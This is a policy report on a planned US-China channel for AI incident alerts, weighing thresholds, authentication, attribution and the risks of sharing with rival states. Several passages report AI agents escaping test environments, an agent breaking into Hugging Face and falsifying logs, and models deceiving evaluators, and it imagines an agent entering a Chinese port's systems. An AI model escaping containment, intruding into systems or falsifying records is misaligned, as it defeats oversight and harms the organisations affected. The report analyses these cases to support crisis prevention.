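On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. A week later neither government had announced a separate date for the November dialogue, and China's public summary still mentioned none of Bessent's specific topics, according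 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

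Bessent described a more specific understanding on television that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These are different promises, and neither specifies how much a person must do, so an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds would also be "involved". The White House put the narrower Lima statement in writing, but according to VOA, no written statement from Shenzhen contains the new understanding.

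Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communication. Defence officials discussed it in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The memorandum could cover a drone that strays off course, but an incident involving a commercial AI agent in a civilian network would be a matter for the new AI channel, if it is working by then.

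### How each government would find out

Suppose an AI agent that an American developer is testing leaves its test environment and enters the cargo-scheduling system of a port in eastern China. Someone must notice that this has happened before anyone can send a warning.

Washington would depend on the developer to report such an event, since no federal law clearly requires companies to do so. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, so that agencies can test the models' hacking abilities. Those tests would not show officials what a model had already done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

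China already has strict rules for cybersecurity incidents. Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a significant incident to the police and to the authority that supervises their industry. For the most serious incidents, that authority then has half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security. Most other companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. They can report before they know the cause, and must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. A leak of more than a million people's personal data, for example, is large enough to report.

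California, by comparison, normally gives AI developers 15 days. Chinese officials could therefore know about the break-in at the port well before American officials knew that an American agent was responsible, and the channel might first be used for a Chinese question rather than an American warning. The governments have described the channel only as a way to send alerts. It would be more useful if either side could also ask whether an agent involved in an incident came from the other country.

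However, the Chinese deadlines start only when someone discovers the incident. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed its models in their systems, and a Chinese port might not notice either.

The rules are also a poor fit for incidents inside Chinese AI companies. They concern harm to networks and data, so a model that evaded its monitoring in a laboratory and damaged nothing would probably fall outside them. The CAC requires security assessments before a company can register a public generative AI service, but it learns little from these about later failures. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and introduces a scale for grading risks, but it is guidance and does not require companies to report incidents. Asia Society calls the framework the closest thing China has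 to an official classification of frontier risks, which makes it a natural starting point for talks on thresholds.

### Deciding whether to notify

EconoTimes reported that Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, but it is often unclear whose model is involved. Anyone can download several of the best Chinese models, so a criminal group in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital without the developer or Beijing knowing. An American company might also run a Chinese model as its own agent. Holding the country where the agent is running responsible would work better than holding the model's country of origin responsible, because the country where it is running can order someone to stop it.

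Experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes the broadest list of the three, which also includes unexpected behaviour by frontier models.

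The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's, because it caused no comparable harm. The agent in the Chinese port would meet Triolo's test from the start, but it would meet Chan's only if ships stopped moving. A model that escaped its monitoring in a Shenzhen laboratory would meet neither test, though Xiao would want the US government to be told about it.

All three might miss the cargo ship case, a near miss that was caused by a chatbot's false report and involved no escaped agent. Yet it seems to have brought the two countries closer to an armed clash than any other known AI incident. To report it, the Pentagon would have had to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel by mistake. It would be easier to share the general lesson, that an unchecked AI summary had almost led to a military operation, without naming the ship or the source of the original data.

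Shoker and colleagues reported in 2023 that their workshop could not settle which behaviour or misuse should count as an incident, or why a state would join an agreement to report it. They suggested distinguishing dangerous new abilities from large-scale misuse. The two need different triggers for reporting because a company can observe misuse as it happens, such as thousands of accounts producing malicious software, while a new ability appears in test results that experts may interpret in several ways.

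Who decides whether an incident meets the threshold may matter as much as the threshold itself. According to Huxiu, the two governments still have to settle who judges whether something is a serious threat to national security, and China does not want the United States to define the term alone. Each state could decide for itself when to send a message but promise to answer any question about an intrusion within a fixed time. That would avoid much of the dispute, because the two states would not have to agree on how serious an event is before answering.

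### The message and its authentication

The governments have not published a format for incident messages. As in the freight company example, a first message about the port should include the time, the affected systems and some evidence that nobody ordered the intrusion. It should also include the internet addresses the agent used, whether the agent is still running and who can stop it. Chan suggested that the two sides could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information of this kind.

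Technical staff could handle most messages. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two governments would have to write that rule down beforehand so that a duty officer knows when a late-night call to the vice-premier is justified.

The recipient must then be sure who sent the message. Shoker and colleagues warned of interactive deepfakes, which can imitate a person in a live conversation, so a familiar voice on the telephone is weak evidence of who is calling. A digital signature is stronger evidence, but AI models found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography still in use in 2026. Random keys like those on the Moscow–Washington line do not depend on a mathematical problem that an AI could learn to solve, but they are secure only if nobody copies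 or reuses them.

The equipment should also be separate from the networks that an incident might disrupt. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American organisation that published Kelly and colleagues, is developing CATALINK, a communications system intended to keep working in a crisis. The United States and China have not said what technology they will use.

Authentication shows only that the message came from the American government, not that the account in it is true.

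### Accident or disguised attack

Xiao fears that a government under pressure could mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate. A government could also make the opposite mistake if an intelligence agency broke into the port on purpose and, once discovered, blamed an escaped AI agent. Chinese investigators would have several kinds of evidence to weigh.

| Evidence | Why it may point to an accident | Why it may mislead |
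|---|---|---|
| The warning arrives before the port notices anything | Attackers seldom reveal themselves early | A spy who has already copied the data loses little by confessing |
| The agent stops when Washington says it will | The sender has found the agent and wants it to stop | A human attacker can stop on schedule too |
| The same agent entered unrelated organisations in other countries | It was probably not aiming at China | An attacker could add other victims as camouflage |
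| The agent left military and other valuable data alone | It was pursuing some other task | An attacker may want only a way back in |
| The developer's records show what the agent was told to do | They can reveal an ordinary test that went wrong | The developer could alter them or leave some out |

Concealment does not reliably show that a person intended an attack. Investigators would normally treat falsified logs as a sign of human intent, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also falsified logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A model trained to hack may behave like a hostile intelligence service without being told to.

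How strongly a warning suggests an accident depends on how much more often such warnings follow accidents than accompany attacks. Suppose Chinese analysts initially think an American intrusion is four times as likely to be deliberate as accidental, then receive a warning before the port has noticed anything. If they believe such warnings are ten times as likely after an accident as during an attack, the odds become 10 to 4 in favour of an accident, or about 71%. If they have learned that spies send false warnings, they may think the warning only twice as likely after an accident. The odds of an accident are then 2 to 4, or about 33%, and an attack still seems the better explanation. A government that used the channel once to cover an operation would weaken its own honest warnings for years.

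A developer could make its records harder to forge by sending a digital fingerprint of them to an outside body every hour during each test. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Investigators would not need to see the records unless an incident occurred, when they could check them against the stored fingerprints. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the records since the fingerprints were sent, but not that the records were complete. No developer is publicly known to have offered this arrangement to a foreign government.

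Even with complete records, it may be unclear who was to blame. Shoker and colleagues discuss the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. The crew misread the situation while relying on an advanced combat system, and it was hard to separate the system's part in the error from theirs. An AI agent might likewise exceed its instructions in a way that its operators could have foreseen. Attributing the incident to the AI could then be accurate but leave out the operators' part in it.

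A third state could also exploit the confusion. Russian hackers might run a stolen American model inside the port, hoping China would blame Washington. The channel would help if Beijing used it to ask Washington before retaliating, although Beijing would have little reason to believe an American denial without evidence.

The port and any other victims could therefore check much of a message about an intrusion against their own logs. Outsiders could check almost nothing in a message about a laboratory incident. Developers publish documents describing their models' abilities and limits, but Shoker and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to verify them and that rivals have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A warning about a laboratory incident would be credible mainly if it was specific enough for engineers to reproduce the fault in their own models.

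### Who would answer

He Lifeng is responsible for the dialogue on the Chinese side. He has direct access to the top leadership but mainly oversees trade and finance, and he needs an office that can answer at any hour. Asia Society's survey of the Chinese bureaucracy suggests several candidates for that role, each with a serious gap.

| Chinese body | What it could contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
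| The CAC and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team | Incident reports, registered AI services and engineers used to technical warnings | Little authority over the armed forces and intelligence services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Reports of software flaws and knowledge of technical standards | Its main job is developing industry |
| Ministry of Public Security | Reports from critical infrastructure and police powers | Its responsibilities overlap with the CAC's |
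| Ministry of State Security | Knowledge of foreign intrusions | It is an intelligence service, so Americans would hesitate to send it technical details |
| Foreign ministry | Experience of official contact with other governments | It lacks the expertise and rank to direct the other bodies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links to leading laboratories and researchers | It is a network without official powers, and does not itself test models |

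CNCERT/CC looks like the best place for technical messages, because response teams already exchange them with foreign counterparts. It would need a way to pass anything political quickly to He's office or the foreign ministry. Huxiu reported in late September that no Chinese body had publicly taken on the job.

The American side is no better organised. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little background in AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, has the most experience of testing frontier models but cannot order a company to do anything. The White House removed the institute's new head in April after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the institute to pause publication of its test results. The Office of the National Cyber Director had tried to take the lead on frontier models, but by 20 November Trump had replaced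 its director. The State Department's risk reduction centre at least has staff on duty around the clock, and it could pass technical questions to the institute.

Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for this mismatch between the people who understand the models and those who can make decisions. It argues that the backing of two presidents can create a channel but cannot keep a process going. It expects the necessary arrangements to take at least one to two years. That seems realistic for a full dialogue, but two staffed contact points should take much less time to set up. Xiao proposes starting with such contact points and adding more formal procedures as trust grows.

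### Reply and follow-up

The September agreement does not require a reply. For the port incident, Beijing should first confirm that it has received the message, since silence could mean a missed email, a broken link or a decision to retaliate. It could then ask Washington to keep the agent's records, and the two sides could set a time for the next message. China could do all of this without accepting the American explanation.

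The most complete proposal for what should happen afterwards is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which calls for a standing body to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures and review incidents once they are over. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world.

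The proposed model for the channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers review encounters between their ships and aircraft. The officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Similar reviews of AI incidents could correct first explanations that had proved wrong.

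But political disputes have stopped this kind of contact before. Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It also suspended a military hotline, which the two countries did not agree to restore until November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The AI dialogue is attached to trade talks, so a new dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it too. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. China objected but went ahead with the meeting.

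The channel would be safer if its technical staff could keep exchanging messages when ministers were not speaking. Shoker and colleagues recommend joint exercises and sharing smaller incidents, partly because states will use a hotline only if they see the dangers similarly. Washington and Beijing could start with a daily test message and an exercise based on the port. Both would expose a wrong number or an unattended inbox before a real incident did, without revealing anything about either country's models.

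## Arguments for and against sharing with rival states

The argument in Washington over telling China about AI dangers does not follow party lines. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to talks, while Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, expected them to lead to theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. In September, Trump administration officials still disagreed about whether to negotiate, and senior officials doubted that an agreement could be enforced or verified, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported. A warning is easier to justify than an agreement because the sender only has to expect it to do more good than harm.

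### Dangers that both sides face

AI incidents cross borders. The American agent that entered an Australian health portal could as easily have entered a Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an economic argument from the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would affect the whole world, as COVID-19 did. Help can also come from a rival state, and Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the break-in at Hugging Face.

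Governments can warn rival states about most incidents by publishing the warning. OpenAI's public statement in July reached Beijing as quickly as it reached Anthropic. A private message is useful when publication would help attackers, for example because a flaw hasn't been fixed, or when the rival owns the affected system. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to share with rivals in the days before a warning becomes public.

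Another argument for sharing is that similar models may fail in similar ways. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Models from four American companies broke out of tests in 2026, but Irregular attributed those cases to one issue. The newest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists as risks models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments and improve themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. American laboratories worry about the same failures, but this does not prove that Chinese and American models have the same faults.

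Some Chinese models may have been trained on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it, which China called groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the accusation is correct, the Chinese models could have picked up faults as well as skills from the American ones. Americans would also have reason to want Chinese warnings, since developers now build about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face from Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

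A warning about one model's safeguards may be useless to the developer of another, because safeguards differ between models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. If the warning described the test that revealed the problem, the recipient could run it on its own model, but a test for dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

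The broadest argument for sharing is that each side gains if the other avoids a disaster. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that both countries become more vulnerable as their models become more capable. Many American policymakers disagree because they see AI as a race that only one country can win. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September, "You cannot do safety from second place." On this view, a failure that sets a Chinese laboratory back six months is good news, and a warning that prevents it helps a competitor. That may be right if the damage stays inside the laboratory, but the United States could also suffer if the failure releases an AI agent onto the internet or helps someone make a pathogen.

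### Accidents that look like attacks

The American proposal of September was partly meant to let each government tell the other when an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the two governments can do this without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities.

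In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argue that the existing lines are unsuitable. Setting up a call on the line between the two defence ministries takes 48 hours' notice, and the people who answer lack expertise in AI. Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. It would carry only technical facts, and staff would keep it working through routine exchanges. Governments would use other channels to deal with attacks attributed to a state.

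This last condition is hard to apply because in the first hours nobody may know whether a state ordered an intrusion, and staff would have to accept messages before finding out. The channel might also go unused. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set one up but is less sure they would use it well. China's silence in earlier crises supports his doubt. Both sides accept that an accident could look like an attack, but they disagree about whether Beijing would answer a warning and believe it.

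### Beijing's fear of containment

Chinese officials have long suspected that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. At the Geneva talks in 2024, they dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and raised American export controls instead, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported.

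The suspicion grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology (The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, 2026). These critics had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, and Washington had already justified export controls on national security grounds.

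Beijing has nonetheless shown concern about the risks. Also in September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, explains that Chen began with threats to political stability, such as a convincing fake video of a senior leader that sets off unrest. Chen wanted stronger Party leadership and better monitoring of risks, without slowing development. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

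These priorities could complicate an incident channel. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Lee notes that this blurs the line between protecting the public and protecting the regime. Beijing might want to report a wave of fake videos as an AI incident, and American officials might see the report as a request to suppress political speech.

The best answer to the fear of containment is to separate warnings about incidents from limits on AI development. China can receive a notice that an agent has escaped without having to train smaller models or buy fewer chips. In The Korea Times, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke recommends keeping safety talks apart from tariffs and chips, and aiming for each government to understand the other's worries rather than to trust it. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, and criticises Beijing for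 having no clear public agenda.

The separation can never be complete, because a government can use the same test result to warn a rival and to ban that rival's products. In a similar case, Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

### A first step or a cover

Supporters hope that exchanging warnings will lead to wider agreements. Sullivan described the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as "a breaking of the seal" that showed the United States and China could agree on something about AI. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that would start with easy exchanges of information and move on to technical cooperation.

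Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for cooperation by their value and the chance of progress. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The lower expectations of those with the most experience negotiating with Beijing are notable, although the sample is weak because it had only 13 people, found largely through personal connections.

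Sceptics worry that either government could use talks to look responsible while it kept competing. Kimmel describes their concern that long negotiations suit China when it wants to prevent change. The Los Angeles Times describes a related pattern, in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions. Many in Washington believe this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Karson and Koh reply that a government can't easily demand concessions for joining a channel it needs itself.

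The United States and China may not need incident sharing equally, though. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, says Washington is keener than Beijing to make military encounters safer. With AI, China might have more to gain at first, because American companies' models caused the best-known incidents and Beijing would probably receive more warnings than it sent. A narrow exchange of facts also leaves less to bargain over than a treaty does. If nothing came of it, the United States would have used some officials' time and given away whatever its messages revealed.

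### What a report gives away

An incident report can reveal how capable a model is. A rival told that an unreleased model took four hours to escape from a well-protected test would learn roughly what the developer has achieved and might guess how. This worries American officials more as their lead shrinks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected. If an agency learned of the incident by spying, even a short message about it could also endanger the agency's source.

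A rival could also use the channel to gather intelligence, for example by asking about an invented incident to see how quickly the other side answered and how much it knew. Both governments have reason to fear this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who supports dialogue because it shows Washington where China succeeds and fails. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remarks would give Chinese officials good reason to say as little as possible.

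Dividing a report into fields, as in the freight company example, removes much of the danger. The two governments could also agree that neither has to answer questions about events inside its laboratories. This would make probing harder but would also exclude some of the precursor signals a rival would most like to know about.

### China's vulnerability rule

Opponents also fear that a rival will use a warning to mount an attack. One test of this objection is China's rule that companies report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule is still in force, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

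According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national response team, which shares vulnerability data with partner organisations. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the armed forces. The state can therefore learn of a flaw before the vendor has repaired it. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that repairs took about nine days in 2018–19, which would leave Chinese hackers roughly a week to use a flaw that almost nobody else knew about.

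Some evidence suggests that they do. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the Ministry of State Security had probably delayed publishing serious flaws in a separate database it ran, so that hackers could use them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that groups based in China were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rule was the likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso admit that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Published warnings also became scarcer. A CNCERT/CC database on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, listed a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022.

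Some evidence points the other way. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, those companies can learn to detect attacks before a fix is ready. Rivalry between agencies may explain part of the fall in published flaws. The United States also keeps some flaws secret for its own spies, though it does not require companies to hand them over.

The rule is therefore a strong reason not to send China details of an unrepaired flaw. It also counts against using CNCERT/CC as the contact point for such details, even though its engineers are well suited to technical messages, because the sender would have to assume that the intelligence service would read them. But the objection has little force against a bare warning such as "Check whether your test environments are connected to the internet", which reveals no flaw that anyone could store and exploit.

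### The 2025 study of cooperation between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined similar dangers in four areas of joint research. For each area, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

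| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data centre | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the parties check only what they already know | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A rival could build in a way to cheat; open development would help |
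| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | Little, though states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible when it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluation: methods of testing models | Mostly indirect | Possible, because ways of drawing out a model's best performance can improve it | Likely in tests of hacking ability | Possible in joint tests that give access to models |

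Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were the easier areas, but they did not advise rivals to avoid the other two. They included standards for AI incidents under protocols. Rivals could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to be reported, and which facts should go to whom.

This is a stronger argument for writing the rules for incident reports together than for exchanging the reports. A report containing the results of a hacking test would carry the dangers of cooperating on evaluation, even if both governments had agreed on the form. But the study's conclusions rest on reasoning rather than measurements, it did not weigh the specific benefits of cooperating in each area, and none of its 22 authors listed a Chinese institution.

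In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. This was close to a bare warning, because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

### When a rival's message is believable

A rival state may lie about an incident. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the recipient cannot check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such a message can still be informative, but only to the extent that the sender and the recipient want the same response.

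Suppose China discovers a danger whose seriousness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The United States wants its response to match the danger, so a danger of 0.3 calls for a response of 0.3. China wants the response to be 0.1 stronger, because American laboratories lose time when they stop to investigate. If the United States believed the exact figures China reported, China would exaggerate each one, and the United States would soon stop believing them.

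The two sides can still use two messages, "minor" for dangers below 0.3 and "serious" for those above it. The Americans respond to each with the average for its range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, China would like a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "minor", and above 0.3 the response to "serious", so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong message. If China wanted a response only 0.05 too strong, three messages could work. If it wanted one 0.25 or more too strong, no message would be believable.

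A scale with two or three levels may therefore be more useful between rivals than a precise score. The model also explains why a warning is easier to believe when the sender would gain little by lying. A warning to stop training a certain kind of model would help the competitor who sent it whether or not it was true, and Beijing sees American calls for a slowdown as self-serving in this way. Falsely warning a rival to check whether its test environment is sealed would gain the sender very little, and an engineer can act on that warning in an hour.

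A government's claim that its AI agent entered a rival's port by accident is more believable if the government also explains how to shut the agent out. A government that was spying would also claim an accident, but it would not explain how to block the agent if it still wanted access. A government may also be believed when its message hurts its own interests. If China announced that a popular Chinese model had a dangerous fault, Chinese companies would lose customers, so other governments would have little reason to suspect a trick.

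Silence from Beijing would be hard to interpret. The Trivium podcast suggests that China might withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with COVID-19. It might also say nothing because it had not noticed the incident. American officials should therefore not treat silence as a sign that Chinese laboratories are safe. This is not a reason to hold back their own warnings, which can prevent harm even if China never sends any.

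### How allies and companies may react

A government that passes too much to a rival may receive less from everyone else. This is a serious risk for Washington because it depends on companies' goodwill. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that companies in the United States and China do not yet give either government the information an incident channel would need. An American developer that expected its report to reach Beijing might leave out the most useful parts. Semafor cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

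The US government could reduce the problem by agreeing with companies beforehand which facts it may pass on. A legal duty to report would also help, though a company can comply and still disclose as little as possible.

US allies have reasons both to support and to oppose sharing with China. A clash between the United States and China would harm Japan and Australia, so they benefit if a warning prevents one. But European officials who had trouble learning about the cryptography findings would resent hearing that Beijing had received the details first. Washington could avoid this by telling allies before China or at the same time, and originator control already requires it to ask before passing on anything an ally supplied. Allies may also want to talk to China directly. Britain has its own AI dialogue with China, and Karson and Koh note that the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry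 has co-chaired it.

### A simple test

A government can compare these gains and risks with a simple rule: share when q × L is greater than r × H. Here q is the chance that sharing prevents a harm to the sender, L is the size of that harm, r is the chance that the rival misuses the information, and H is the size of the harm that misuse would do to the sender. The figures below are invented.

| | Bare warning | Full technical report |
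|---|---|---|
| Chance of averting the harm (q) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Size of the harm (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of misuse (r) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cost of misuse (H) | 50 | 50 |
| Expected gain (q × L) | 10 | 13 |
| Expected cost (r × H) | 1 | 10 |
| Net gain | 9 | 3 |

Both options pass the test, but the bare warning has three times the net benefit of the full report, because the technical details add 3 to the expected gain and 9 to the expected loss. A government that tested only the full report would miss the better option.

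With the other figures fixed, the full report becomes the better choice if the chance of misuse falls below 0.08 or the harm exceeds 300. The chance of misuse might fall that low if the software's maker had already released a fix. The harm might be that high if an American AI agent were still running in a Chinese military network and the details would help China stop it.

Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, and the test leaves out at least three things, including the fact that governments deal with each other repeatedly. If a bare warning made a useful Chinese warning, worth 60, 5 percentage points more likely, the net gain would rise from 9 to 12. After several years without a reply, American officials should stop counting the extra 3, but the original 9 would remain.

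The test also leaves out deception. A recipient that suspects a trick may do nothing, and if this reduced q from 0.10 to 0.01, sending the bare warning would gain nothing. False warnings from the rival would also waste engineers' time and might lead them to ignore the next real one.

Finally, the test omits the trust of allies and companies. If they responded to either kind of message by sharing fewer reports, and this reduced the message's value to the sender by 4, the bare warning would still be worth 5, but the full report would be worth −1.

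### How Russia differs

Russia has no known developer close to the frontier, so it has fewer comparable failures to report and less use for warnings about training frontier models. Russian officials also have less reason than Chinese officials to see safety talks as a way to stop their country from catching up. The war in Ukraine makes misuse more likely, because Russian hackers could use the details of an attack to target Ukraine or the countries that support it. Allies would also object more strongly to sharing with Russia than with China.

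Suppose the chance of misuse rises to 0.04 for a bare warning and 0.30 for a full report, while the invented values for q, L and H stay the same. Sharing the warning still yields a gain of 8, but sharing the full report now yields a loss of 2.

Mistaking an accident for an attack would be at least as dangerous with Russia, because of its nuclear arsenal. If an American AI agent entered a Russian military network, Washington would have a strong reason to tell Moscow quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion. It could use the risk reduction centres, which have carried messages between the two governments for decades, whereas the line to Beijing is new.

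## Wider forums that rival states can join

Governments can exclude rivals from an alliance's information sharing and still meet them in other forums. By December 2026, several bodies that included China, and some that included Russia, had discussed AI risks. None is publicly known to pass confidential AI incident reports between governments, but several could take on part of that work.

| Forum | Who belongs | What could pass through it | Who runs it | Status in early December 2026 |
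|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Undecided | Test results, lessons from incidents | Undecided | Canadian proposal |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all regions, none representing a government | Published findings | The experts, with UN staff in support | Working |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Definitions and policy | The UN | Next session in May 2027 |
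| UN Security Council | 15 states, always including China, Russia and the United States | Public statements and complaints | A different member each month | Held a meeting on frontier AI in September |
| Institution suggested in the "Call for Control" | Potentially all UN members | Standards, notice that a model has crossed a threshold | Undecided | An idea to explore |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 states, including China and Russia | Undecided | A headquarters in Shanghai | Founded in July |
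| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts and government nominees, including Chinese ones | Published research | An independent chair, with British staff | Second edition out in February |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, mainly Chinese and Western | Technical ideas | A non-profit organisation | Occasional meetings since 2023 |
| Clearing house | Whoever accepted its rules | Reports without identifying details | A neutral host | Does not exist |

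### Canada's technology stability board

In September 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, proposed an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 governments created the FSB in 2009, after losses at American and European banks had spread around the world faster than regulators could follow. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, including China and Russia, and a few other financial centres.

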